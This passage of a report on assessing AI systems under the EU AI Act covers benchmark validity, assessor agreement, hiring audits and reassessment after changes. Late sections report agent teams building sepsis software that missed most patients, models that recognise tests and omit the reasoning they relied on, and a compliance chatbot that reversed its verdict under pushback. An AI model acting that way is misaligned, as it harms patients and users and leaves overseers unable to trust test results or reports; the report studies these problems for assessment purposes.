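| Robustness | Mainly whether answers survive misspellings, dialect and rewording, and stay consistent | 0.53 to 0.90 |
| Cyberattack resilience | Whether users can make the model break its instructions | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence is calibrated | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Fairness | Whether judgements about income depend on sex, and recommendations on protected characteristics | 0.37 to 0.63 |
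| Copyright | Whether the model reproduces passages from certain books | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Privacy | Whether it reveals certain people's personal details | 1 for every model |
| Traceability | Whether its text carries a detectable watermark | 0 for every model |
| Training data | Toxicity and bias in the data | Not run, for lack of access |
| Explainability, corrigibility | No benchmark | None |

The models tested are now outdated, but the gaps in the tests are still informative. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for explainability and no clear technical definition of corrigibility, meaning people's ability to correct or reverse an outcome. The other four requirements without a benchmark call for forms or summaries. The privacy and copyright tests gave nearly perfect scores because the researchers didn't have most models' training data and had to guess which books and personal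 details a model might have memorised, so those scores are better treated as inconclusive.

The interpretability score relies on calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can still give a recruiter no idea why it ranked someone low. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration captures only part of the requirement. They also averaged the scores, so strengths could offset weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo came first overall with 0.84 but scored only 0.50 on fairness.

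A benchmark score is useful only if it reflects the property the assessor cares about, a requirement researchers call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 17% included random sampling, without which the 3/n bound has no clear meaning. Nearly half the definitions the papers gave were contested, including that of harmlessness.

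In their example, a mathematics exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle awkward ones. Similarly, a model could do well on a fairness benchmark about income and still mark down CVs with career breaks.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends using formal measurement models from psychology. It argues that fixing individual benchmarks is not enough to reliably estimate a model's underlying ability. The most useful study for an assessor would check whether models with better benchmark scores also make fewer errors in actual hiring or credit systems. If they don't, a provider has little reason to include the scores in its evidence.

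COMPL-AI's developers are replacing many of the original tests, partly because some benchmarks have become too easy or their questions have leaked into training data, according to ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* page on GitHub. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. The current list has no tests for privacy, copyright, explainability or corrigibility, so the update has not yet filled the main gaps. INSAIT and LatticeFlow have used the framework to test smaller versions of DeepSeek's models and reported significant compliance gaps. Such results can point to weaknesses, but Guldimann and colleagues stress that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, and it tests a model without the system around it.

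BNP Paribas built its dashboard on the same framework, and the results show that an overall score can mislead. Quériaux and colleagues tested four models against five of the requirements. All four scored 1.000 on robustness because the proper test couldn't run and a simpler check replaced it. They also all scored 0.728 on privacy, because that test scanned a set of artificial documents instead of the model. The dashboard marks the robustness result as a substitute, but both figures still count towards its overall "Trust Factor", adding about 35 points out of 100 for every model. Recalculated without them, the score for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B would fall from 58.9 to about 41, just above the dashboard's lowest band.

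## Would two assessors reach the same verdict?

Two assessors could run every test in the last section correctly and still disagree about the CV-ranking system. Suppose the provider again allows at most 5% of qualified applicants to be ranked in the bottom half. The first assessor tests applications for office jobs and measures 4%. The second includes warehouse jobs, where CVs are shorter, and measures 7%. Both find that two datasets have no description. The first treats this as a minor gap because an engineer remembers where the data came from, while the second counts it as a breach of Article 10. The first also lets good results elsewhere make up for a gap and would pass the system, while the second expects a system to meet every requirement and would fail it.

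Assessor agreement is the extent to which different assessors reach the same verdict on the same evidence. In practice, assessors also choose which evidence to gather, so they would probably agree less often than when they are given the same file.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two assessors each judge the same 100 criteria:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
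| First assessor passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First assessor fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 criteria, which sounds good. But both pass most things, so they would often agree even if they never looked at the system. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

- κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the two assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave passes and fails at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

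- pₒ = (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80
- pₑ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
- κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The table is more informative for a provider than the kappa. When one assessor passes a criterion, the other agrees in 70 of 80 cases, but when one fails a criterion, the other agrees in only 10 of 20. A provider that fails could reasonably ask for a second opinion, since each failed criterion would have an even chance of passing.

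Kappa becomes hard to interpret when nearly everything passes. If two assessors both pass 94 of 100 criteria and each fails three that the other passes, they agree 94% of the time, but kappa is about −0.03. Something similar happened in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), in which five experts checked facts that a software tool had extracted from the documentation of two AI systems. They judged the facts correct 62 times out of 72, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that works for more than two people, was −0.03. With so few negative answers, the statistic can't distinguish careful experts from careless ones. A study of assessors should therefore include systems with real faults and publish the full table of verdicts as well as kappa.

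### People and AI models judging compliance

There is little direct evidence on whether two assessors of an AI system would agree. The closest comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), in which three legal experts read each of 120 excerpts from technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely the system in each excerpt was to comply with one article of the Act. Agreement between the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

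Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The experts disagreed most, on average, about Article 10 on data and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The sharpest disagreement was over risk management for a credit-scoring system, where the scores were 1, 5 and 5.

These experts were law students, law graduates and lawyers, not auditors, and a language model wrote the excerpts. Their task was easier than a real assessor's in one way, because they all read the same excerpt and didn't have to decide what to test. But a real assessor can ask the provider what an unclear sentence means.

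*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used more practised scorers. Two researchers independently scored ten AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. They agreed on 85.2% of the scores, with a kappa of 0.67. Agreement was only five percentage points higher than in the invented table, but kappa was much higher because the scores were more evenly split, so chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement.

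Agreement between scorers had risen to 89.4% by *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so they disagreed on about 11 indicators in 100. After seeing their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators out of 100. Whether an assessor goes back to the company for better evidence may therefore matter more than which assessor reads the file.

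Marino and colleagues gave ten AI models the same excerpts as the experts and compared the models' scores with the experts' median. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. These figures don't show that the models are more reliable than the experts, because a median removes the effect of one very strict or lenient person and is therefore easier to match than a single expert. The weakest model was also consistently generous, scoring 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and 1.7% below it.

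The compliance checkers that companies can already use are less reassuring. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them and found inconsistent and irreproducible results. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. A tool that changes its verdict when a provider argues is not an independent assessor, even if its first answer was sensible. In another example, the same prompt produced a wrong answer with one underlying model and the right answer with a newer one. Only four or five of the 12 tools covered each of Articles 9 to 15.

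### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required something close to an assessment of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest share. The law sets no pass mark, though many people apply the 0.8 limit mentioned earlier.

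This is a much narrower task than checking compliance with the AI Act, and the formula fits on one line. Even so, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits by 11 auditors. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if each group is compared with the most selected one. In most of these cases, the auditors had differed in how they interpreted which groups could be used for that comparison. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

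Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A, 340 of 1,000 from group B and 9 of 15 from group C. Group C has the highest selection rate, 60%, but makes up less than 1% of the applicants.

- impact ratio for B, compared with C = 0.34 / 0.60 ≈ 0.57
- impact ratio for B, compared with A = 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85

One auditor would report a serious disparity and the other would report none, from the same data and the same formula.

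The auditors also chose different kinds of data. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Others used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the result had nothing to do with the tool. The real records often lacked applicants' race or sex, and two careful auditors could defend different assumptions about those applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, or 28% if they resembled the rest.

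The officials who checked these audits also disagreed. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer protection agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential issues.

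The difference is striking, but nobody can calculate a kappa from it because the 17 issues could involve 17 companies or only a few. They are also only potential issues, so some may be false alarms. A likely cause of the difference is that the agency, as DLA Piper reports, hadn't used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, read the result as a sign of gaps in the agency's review criteria.

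The agency has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). If the Comptroller's staff repeated the exercise with another 32 companies and published both sets of verdicts company by company, the city would learn whether these changes had improved the agency's reviews.

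### Schools, hospitals and restaurants

Inspectors in other fields have faced the same question for longer. Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) describes how England's school inspectorate sent two inspectors to the same school on the same day to decide independently whether it was still good or needed a full inspection. They agreed in 22 of 24 schools. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.83.

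This is encouraging, because the two inspectors sometimes carried out quite different activities in the same school and still usually reached the same decision. But the sample was small, and the inspectors presumed at the start that each school was still good. Schools Week's *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first* adds that the inspectors were relatively senior, that Ofsted hasn't repeated this kind of study, and that nobody has tested the reliability of the worst grade, "Inadequate". Failing verdicts are the ones that most need checking, for AI systems as well as schools.

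Hospital inspectors agreed more about the quality of a service than about which category a description belonged in. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, asked 286 inspectors to rate ten short descriptions of hospital services and assign each to a category, such as safety or leadership. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was about 0.79 for individual inspectors' ratings but only 0.34 for their categories. When the researchers simulated groups of five inspectors voting, alpha rose to 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for categories.

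Assessors under the AI Act could easily have the same difficulty. If a hiring system performs badly for older applicants because the training data contain few of them, one assessor could record a failure under Article 10 and another under Article 15. They would agree about the fault, but an article-by-article comparison would count two disagreements. A study should therefore compare the faults assessors found as well as the articles they recorded them under.

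Restaurant inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, did much worse than the school inspectors. Even when they observed identical conditions, they disagreed nearly 60% of the time, according to Ho, who ran a trial there.

A shorter list of yes-or-no questions would probably raise agreement in all these fields. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) explains that the inspectorate doesn't do this because few people would think a multiple-choice test was a good way to judge a school, even though two teams would be more likely to reach the same judgement. Similarly, assessors could all agree that the CV-ranking system has a stop button without learning whether recruiters know when to press it.

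### How combining scores changes the verdict

Even if two assessors agree on every score, they can reach different verdicts by combining the scores differently. Suppose they score two hiring products out of 10 for accuracy, robustness, logging, documentation and fairness:

| Rule | Product A: 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | Product B: 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.6 | 7 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | B |
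| Maximum | 9 | 7 | A |

The maximum is clearly the wrong rule for a verdict, although the Certification Readiness Matrix published the highest score in each cell. An average lets good logs make up for discrimination, and it can also hide disagreement between assessors. If one assessor gave product A a 2 for fairness and another gave it a 6, with all other scores equal, their averages would be 7.6 and 8.4, and they would seem to agree.

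The Act works more like a minimum rule, since a high-risk system has to meet every requirement that applies to it. The drawback is that every extra criterion is another chance for an assessor to fail a sound system by mistake. Take the 66 activities in the framework of Buscemi and colleagues, and suppose that an assessor wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently of the others:

- chance of at least one wrong failure = 1 − 0.98⁶⁶ ≈ 74%

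A second assessor could recheck every failure. If the second assessor wrongly failed systems equally often and independently, the chance of a mistaken failure would fall to about 3%. But rechecking would also miss more real faults. If each assessor independently recognises a real fault 80% of the time, both will recognise it only 64% of the time. It would be better to settle each disputed failure with more evidence, such as another test, than with a vote.

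Assessors can also publish the separate scores without combining them. This is the most transparent option, because an employer can see the 2 for fairness and decide what to do about it. But it makes comparing ten products on 66 criteria harder, so many schemes offer an overall grade.

Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), an unsigned working draft from an AI auditing firm, tries to do both. It would grade systems from A to E on fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance, using a "conservative average" and "floor rules". A floor rule could, for example, cap a system's overall grade at D if it gets an E for fairness. The draft also separates test scores from facts the auditor has verified and from the auditor's own judgements. Other schemes should copy this separation, because it would let readers see which parts of a grade another assessor would be most likely to change.

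Whatever the rule, it should be public. According to *Wisdom of patients*, England's hospital regulator used unpublished rules to combine ratings for individual services into an overall rating. A hospital that disagreed with its overall rating would have found it hard to tell whether the inspectors had misjudged a service or the rule had produced an odd result.

### A study with planted defects

Two assessors can agree and both be wrong. If they pass every system, for example, they agree completely but catch no faults. To find out whether assessors are right, researchers need to test them on systems whose faults are already known.

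A good study could use 50 hiring and credit systems. The organisers would plant three serious defects in each of 20 systems and none in the other 30. One defect could be in the documents, such as an accuracy figure that the provider's own test results contradict. Another could be in the data, such as applicants who appear in both the training and the test set. The third could be in the system's behaviour, such as a penalty for career breaks. The defects should range from obvious to subtle, so that the results show how subtle a defect can be before assessors start to miss it.

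Fifteen independent teams would each assess ten systems, so that every system goes to three teams. The teams wouldn't know how many systems had defects. They would choose their own scope and tests, as they would in a real assessment. For each system, they would record the faults they found, a verdict on each requirement and an overall result.

Real systems will also have faults that nobody planted, so a panel with full access should examine all 50 systems first. When a team reports something unexpected, the panel should decide whether it is a real fault, without knowing which team reported it. The organisers would also have to keep the teams apart. Ofsted used observers at four of its inspections and dropped one inspection from the results because the lead inspector had influenced the other inspector.

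After submitting their verdicts, the three teams for each system would receive the same complete file of evidence and judge it again. If kappa rose from 0.4 to 0.8, most of the disagreement would have come from what the teams chose to examine, and a standard could fix that by prescribing a minimum scope. If kappa barely changed, the teams would be interpreting the same evidence differently, and they would need clearer criteria or better training. Both problems occurred in Ofsted's study, where inspectors read the same evidence differently at one of the two disputed schools and had spoken to different people at the other.

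The published results should include at least these figures:

| Measure | Result that would justify some trust | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found | 90% of 60 | A true detection rate above 80% |
| Sound systems failed | None of 30 | A true false alarm rate below 10% |
| Kappa for the overall verdict | At least 0.8 | Agreement well above chance, give or take about 0.17 |

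The first two conclusions hold with 95% confidence. In both, each defect or sound system counts as one observation, even though three teams examine it, because if one team misses a defect, the others probably will too. Defects in the same system may also be similarly hard to find, in which case the study would need more systems.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and emergency-call software should face stricter ones. To see what they would mean for a buyer, suppose 20 of every 100 systems on the market have a serious defect. Assessors who catch 80% of the defective systems and wrongly fail 10% of the sound ones would pass 76 systems, 4 of them defective. A pass would reduce the buyer's risk of getting a defective system from 20% to about 5%. But a third of the systems they failed (8 of 24) would be sound, so providers would need a way to appeal.

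A detection rate of 80% also means that assessors will often miss at least one defect when a system has several. If a system has three defects and assessors find each one independently, they will almost certainly find at least one, but they will find all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). If they report only one and the provider fixes it, the system may pass with the other two still present.

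Marino and colleagues cite an estimate of €7,500 for one compliance assessment. At that price, the 150 assessments would cost about €1.1 million, and thorough testing would cost more. The European Commission has a good reason to pay for the study, because it must consider how well internal control works before deciding whether to require notified bodies for hiring or credit systems. The study could help answer that by including teams that work as a provider's own staff would.

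### Training and accreditation

If assessors disagree, training is the obvious remedy, and some experimental evidence suggests it can work. In King County, a randomly chosen half of the restaurant inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting alongside a colleague. The two inspectors scored each restaurant independently, and the county used the differences to decide what to cover in training. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, found that this raised the number of violations detected by 17% to 19% and appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors.

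AI assessors could do the same with shared case files. The strict and lenient experts in AIReg-Bench might have moved closer together if they had compared their scores on ten excerpts before starting. Hiring only lawyers or only engineers would probably help less. Boyd and colleagues found that inspectors' professional backgrounds explained very little of their disagreement, and they recommend clear definitions and training instead. An AI assessment also needs both legal and technical knowledge, since a lawyer may not recognise data leakage and an engineer may not know which differences in treatment are legal.

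Formal accreditation will cover only some assessors. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compares types of audit and finds that accreditation applies mainly to external inspection and certification, while a provider's own team can carry out an internal conformity assessment. Most Annex III systems will take that internal route, where the assessors also have a conflict of interest.

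Accreditation would be more useful if it depended on finding faults as well as on qualifications and procedures. Each team could assess a few systems containing ten planted defects in total, and would need to find at least eight to pass. A team that normally finds 90% of defects would pass about 93% of the time, and one that finds only half would pass about 5% of the time. Ten defects are too few to rank good teams, since a team that finds eight could have a true detection rate from about 50% to 94%. The organisers would also need new defects every year, because teams would soon learn to look for the old ones.

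## Does an assessment still hold when the system changes or acts on its own?

Suppose the CV-ranking system passes every test in January. In February the provider retrains it on newer applications. In March an employer lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, and in April the supplier of the underlying language model replaces that model with a new version. The version tested in January is no longer in use. Whether the Act requires a new assessment depends largely on which changes the provider planned for in January.

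### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its current deployer will use the changed version, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, sets out the definition. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

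The word "affects" is hard to interpret. Retraining that cuts the error rate from 4% to 3% affects how well the system meets Article 15, but nobody would call it a breach. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page is even broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Read literally, that wording would include a large share of ordinary updates.

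CERRE points to a narrower reading of "substantial" change in the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if the first risk assessment didn't allow for it, it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and the manufacturer has to add safeguards as a result. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer who has to reassess a product can also skip tests of anything the change didn't affect.

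The Act has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as "automatically adapting", which fits a system that learns from every recruiter's click better than one that engineers retrain each month. But the general definition of a substantial change already leaves out planned changes, so monthly retraining probably doesn't need the exception.

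This gives providers a reason to write very broad plans. A plan that allowed "retraining on any suitable data" could cover almost any change. It would be better to accept a plan only if it names the data, the parts of the system that may change, and the limits that each new version must meet. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. This is a fair argument, but companies with an interest in light rules, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series its paper appeared in. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes fall under the regime.

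### A system retrained every month

Suppose the provider's plan allows it to retrain the CV-ranking system each month on the latest twelve months of applications, without changing the model type, its inputs or its purpose. Each version must put fewer than 5% of qualified applicants in the bottom half, and the error rates for women and men may differ by at most 3 percentage points.

These limits have to be fixed. If the plan only required each version to be at most 0.3 points worse than the previous one, the error rate could double in a year without any update breaking the rule:

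- error rate after twelve updates = 3% + 12 × 0.3 = 6.6%

Monthly testing also gives chance more opportunities. In the earlier test with 400 qualified applicants, the assessor could accept at most 12 errors. A system with a true error rate of 3% would fail that test in about five months out of twelve. The provider might respond by retraining until a version passes, which creates the opposite problem. If it tries twelve versions that each have a true error rate of exactly 5%, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as:

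- 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The provider should therefore record every attempt, including failures. It could also test 2,000 qualified applicants each time. The 3% system would then almost always pass, but recruiters would have to judge thousands of CVs a month.

For a monthly check that takes less work, the provider can keep a copy of the version that went through the full assessment and run it beside the new one. Suppose both versions rank the same 2,000 applications, and 60 of them land in the top half under one version and the bottom half under the other. Recruiters only need to judge those 60. If the new version moved 18 qualified applicants down and 7 up, it misplaces 11 more qualified applicants than the old one. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The comparison measures only the change between versions, so the provider still needs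 to run the full test from time to time to measure the error rate.

Other changes are harder to classify. Most of those in this table come from CERRE's example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within the planned limits | No |
| Releasing a version that exceeds the limits | Probably, because the plan doesn't cover it |
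| The employer changes the scoring weights or the cut-off | Unclear, unless the provider assessed that range of settings |
| The employer uses the system for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones | Unclear; the tests covered only entry-level applicants, so it should at least repeat them |
| The employer also ranks its own staff for promotion and adds video analysis | Very likely |
| The supplier replaces the underlying language model | Unclear, unless the plan covers it |

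An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, but CERRE finds no direct duty for the employer to tell the original provider about the change.

### Monitoring after sale

An assessment can also go out of date even if nobody changes the system. If applicants start writing their CVs with AI, for example, a model trained on older CVs may rank them badly.

Article 72 of the amended Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to evaluate whether it still complies. They must base this on a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, three months before the requirements apply to hiring systems.

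Much of the data will have to come from deployers, and it can easily miss the most important errors. An employer only learns how well the people it hired perform, so a hiring system could rank a growing number of qualified applicants too low without this showing up in the monitoring data. To detect this, the plan should have recruiters review a random sample of low-ranked CVs without seeing the ranks.

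Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, these include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring system could qualify even if nobody is physically harmed.

### Systems built on another company's model

Many providers will build their systems on a general-purpose model they can't retrain or inspect. Article 53 requires the company that provides the model to give them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. Under Annex XII, this must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, its acceptable uses, the formats it accepts, what they need to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data.

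That is useful for engineers, but it leaves out much of what an assessor needs. An assessor who knows that the training data came from public websites still can't tell whether it included the CVs in the test. If the provider reaches the model through an online service, the assessor can't examine the weights and may not know what filters or instructions the supplier adds. If the supplier publishes test results, they are unlikely to cover this employer's applicants.

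The provider can try to get more through the written agreement that Article 25 requires. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a written agreement will work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its maker. However, an assessor can examine such a model's weights directly.

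An update from outside can invalidate the assessment. In CERRE's example, the vendor of a hiring system replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. The newer model may be better in general but worse at ranking CVs. Whether the swap is a substantial modification depends again on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A provider can hardly have tested a model that didn't exist yet, so an anticipated swap should count as planned only if the provider repeats the relevant tests before using the new model.

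For that, the provider needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version and gives it enough notice before the supplier withdraws that version. It should also check that the version stays fixed, for example by running the same 200 CVs through the system every night and comparing the ranks. If an unannounced update changed the outcome for 2% of CVs, the chance of noticing it on the first night would be about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Some models give slightly different answers each time, so the provider would first have to measure the normal variation.

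### Systems that feed other systems

CERRE also describes a hospital where four AI systems pass results to one another. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. After surgery, system C monitors patients for deterioration, using tighter alarm thresholds for those system A rated high-risk. The maker of system A then releases a planned update that makes the system more accurate for elderly patients. The update would probably not be a substantial modification, but it changes which patients get the tighter thresholds.

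With some invented numbers, suppose system C catches 95% of deteriorating patients under tight thresholds and 80% under loose ones. Of 1,000 patients who deteriorate, system A used to rate 600 high-risk and now rates 500 high-risk:

- caught before the update = 600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.80 = 890
- caught after the update = 500 × 0.95 + 500 × 0.80 = 875

System C misses 15 more patients, although nobody changed it and system A improved. Article 72 requires monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but each maker sees only its own product. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, and it should test the whole chain whenever one part changes.

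### Agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, usually by operating other software. A hiring agent might search for candidates, read their CVs, write to them, and book interviews. It could make a reasonable choice at each step and still end up contacting only people from two universities.

An assessor therefore has to judge complete tasks. This requires more testing, because 300 ten-step tasks count as at most 300 independent observations in the 3/n bound, not 3,000. Testing each step separately and multiplying the success rates could give an estimate that is too low or too high, since an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it.

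An agent's permissions are easier to check than its behaviour. If the agent's account can't send rejections, an assessor can confirm this in a few minutes, however unpredictable the agent is. Allowing the agent to send them later would be a strong reason for a new assessment. CERRE lists new tools and greater autonomy among the changes that may affect compliance.

The Act's rules on intended purpose fit agents less well. They depend on somebody deciding to use a system for a high-risk purpose such as hiring. CERRE describes a general-purpose agent, connected to all of a company's software, that might screen applicants as part of a broader task. Nobody chose that high-risk use, so there may be no conformity assessment to compare the agent's behaviour with, and it is unclear who would count as the provider. Until there is guidance, a company could avoid the problem by blocking such agents from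 its recruitment software.

### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The stated goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

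The single agent wrote all the software. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

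In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. Testing one agent therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave, and neither does testing the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

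That calculation alone can't prove the cause. An AI model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

Changing how the teams worked gives stronger evidence. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Together, these two changes raised the sepsis score about 32 points above the ordinary team's. Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

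The study covered only Anthropic's models. It treats the single agent's choice as correct, although a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. The teams built software but did not run it, so the results apply most directly to providers that use agents to develop high-risk systems.

Even so, they are a good reason not to add up separate assessments. All eight parts of the sepsis software could have worked as specified while the whole system missed most of the patients. An assessor should test the complete system and ask who, or which agent, is responsible for the overall result. A provider that replaces one agent with a team should treat this as a change of software architecture, even if the model stays the same.

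### Models that recognise tests

Most of the tests described so far rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use. This is becoming less certain for the most capable models. Some recent models write during a test that this may be a test. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but they don't always include the reasoning they relied on, so assessors can't count on reading it to settle the matter. Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence as models improve. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

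The problem is smaller for a simple credit scorer than for an agent built on one of these models. An assessor should judge the agent more by independent records of what it did in ordinary use, such as the emails it sent, than by its test results or its own explanations of its actions. These records exist only after release, so the provider should start with few users and limited permissions.

### The Trustworthy AI Posture proposal

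If both systems and their surroundings keep changing, one answer is to assess them continuously. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a way to do this that borrows from cybersecurity, where companies monitor their safeguards continuously instead of inspecting them once a year.

An organisation starts with a claim, such as "recruiters review every rejection". It breaks the claim into objectives, links each one to a source of evidence, and sets a threshold. For this claim, software could read the log every night and check that at least 99% of rejections have a recruiter's decision attached. Each check passes or fails, and the organisation can combine the results for one system, for all its systems, and eventually across organisations. The checks run on a schedule or whenever something changes, such as the model version.

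The method separates what to check from how to check it, so a company could replace one country's requirements with another's and keep the same checking process. It would also detect a missing log within a day, while an annual audit might take months.

There is little evidence that continuous assurance works. Lupo and colleagues rated 13 existing frameworks, including capAI, and found that none was ready for continuous assurance in all three of governance, operations and audit. Their own framework was, but they had designed the benchmark around the same model of assurance, so a good score was likely. The benchmark also measures how fully a framework specifies automated assurance, not whether it finds faults. They have applied their framework only once, mapping one of the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. This example and their own benchmark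 are weak support for their conclusion that the framework is ready for operation. A convincing trial would plant faults in running systems and measure how many the checks detected, how quickly, and with how many false alarms.

A company that runs 200 checks a night, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would average two false alarms a night, and its staff might soon stop investigating them. Automated checks also tend to measure what is easy to log. Like any log of approvals, the nightly check can't establish whether recruiters opened the CVs, so the company would still need the study with planted errors.

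### The four assurance levels

Some systems need closer and more frequent scrutiny than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The levels differ in how much time and access auditors get, and therefore in how confident auditors can be in their conclusions.

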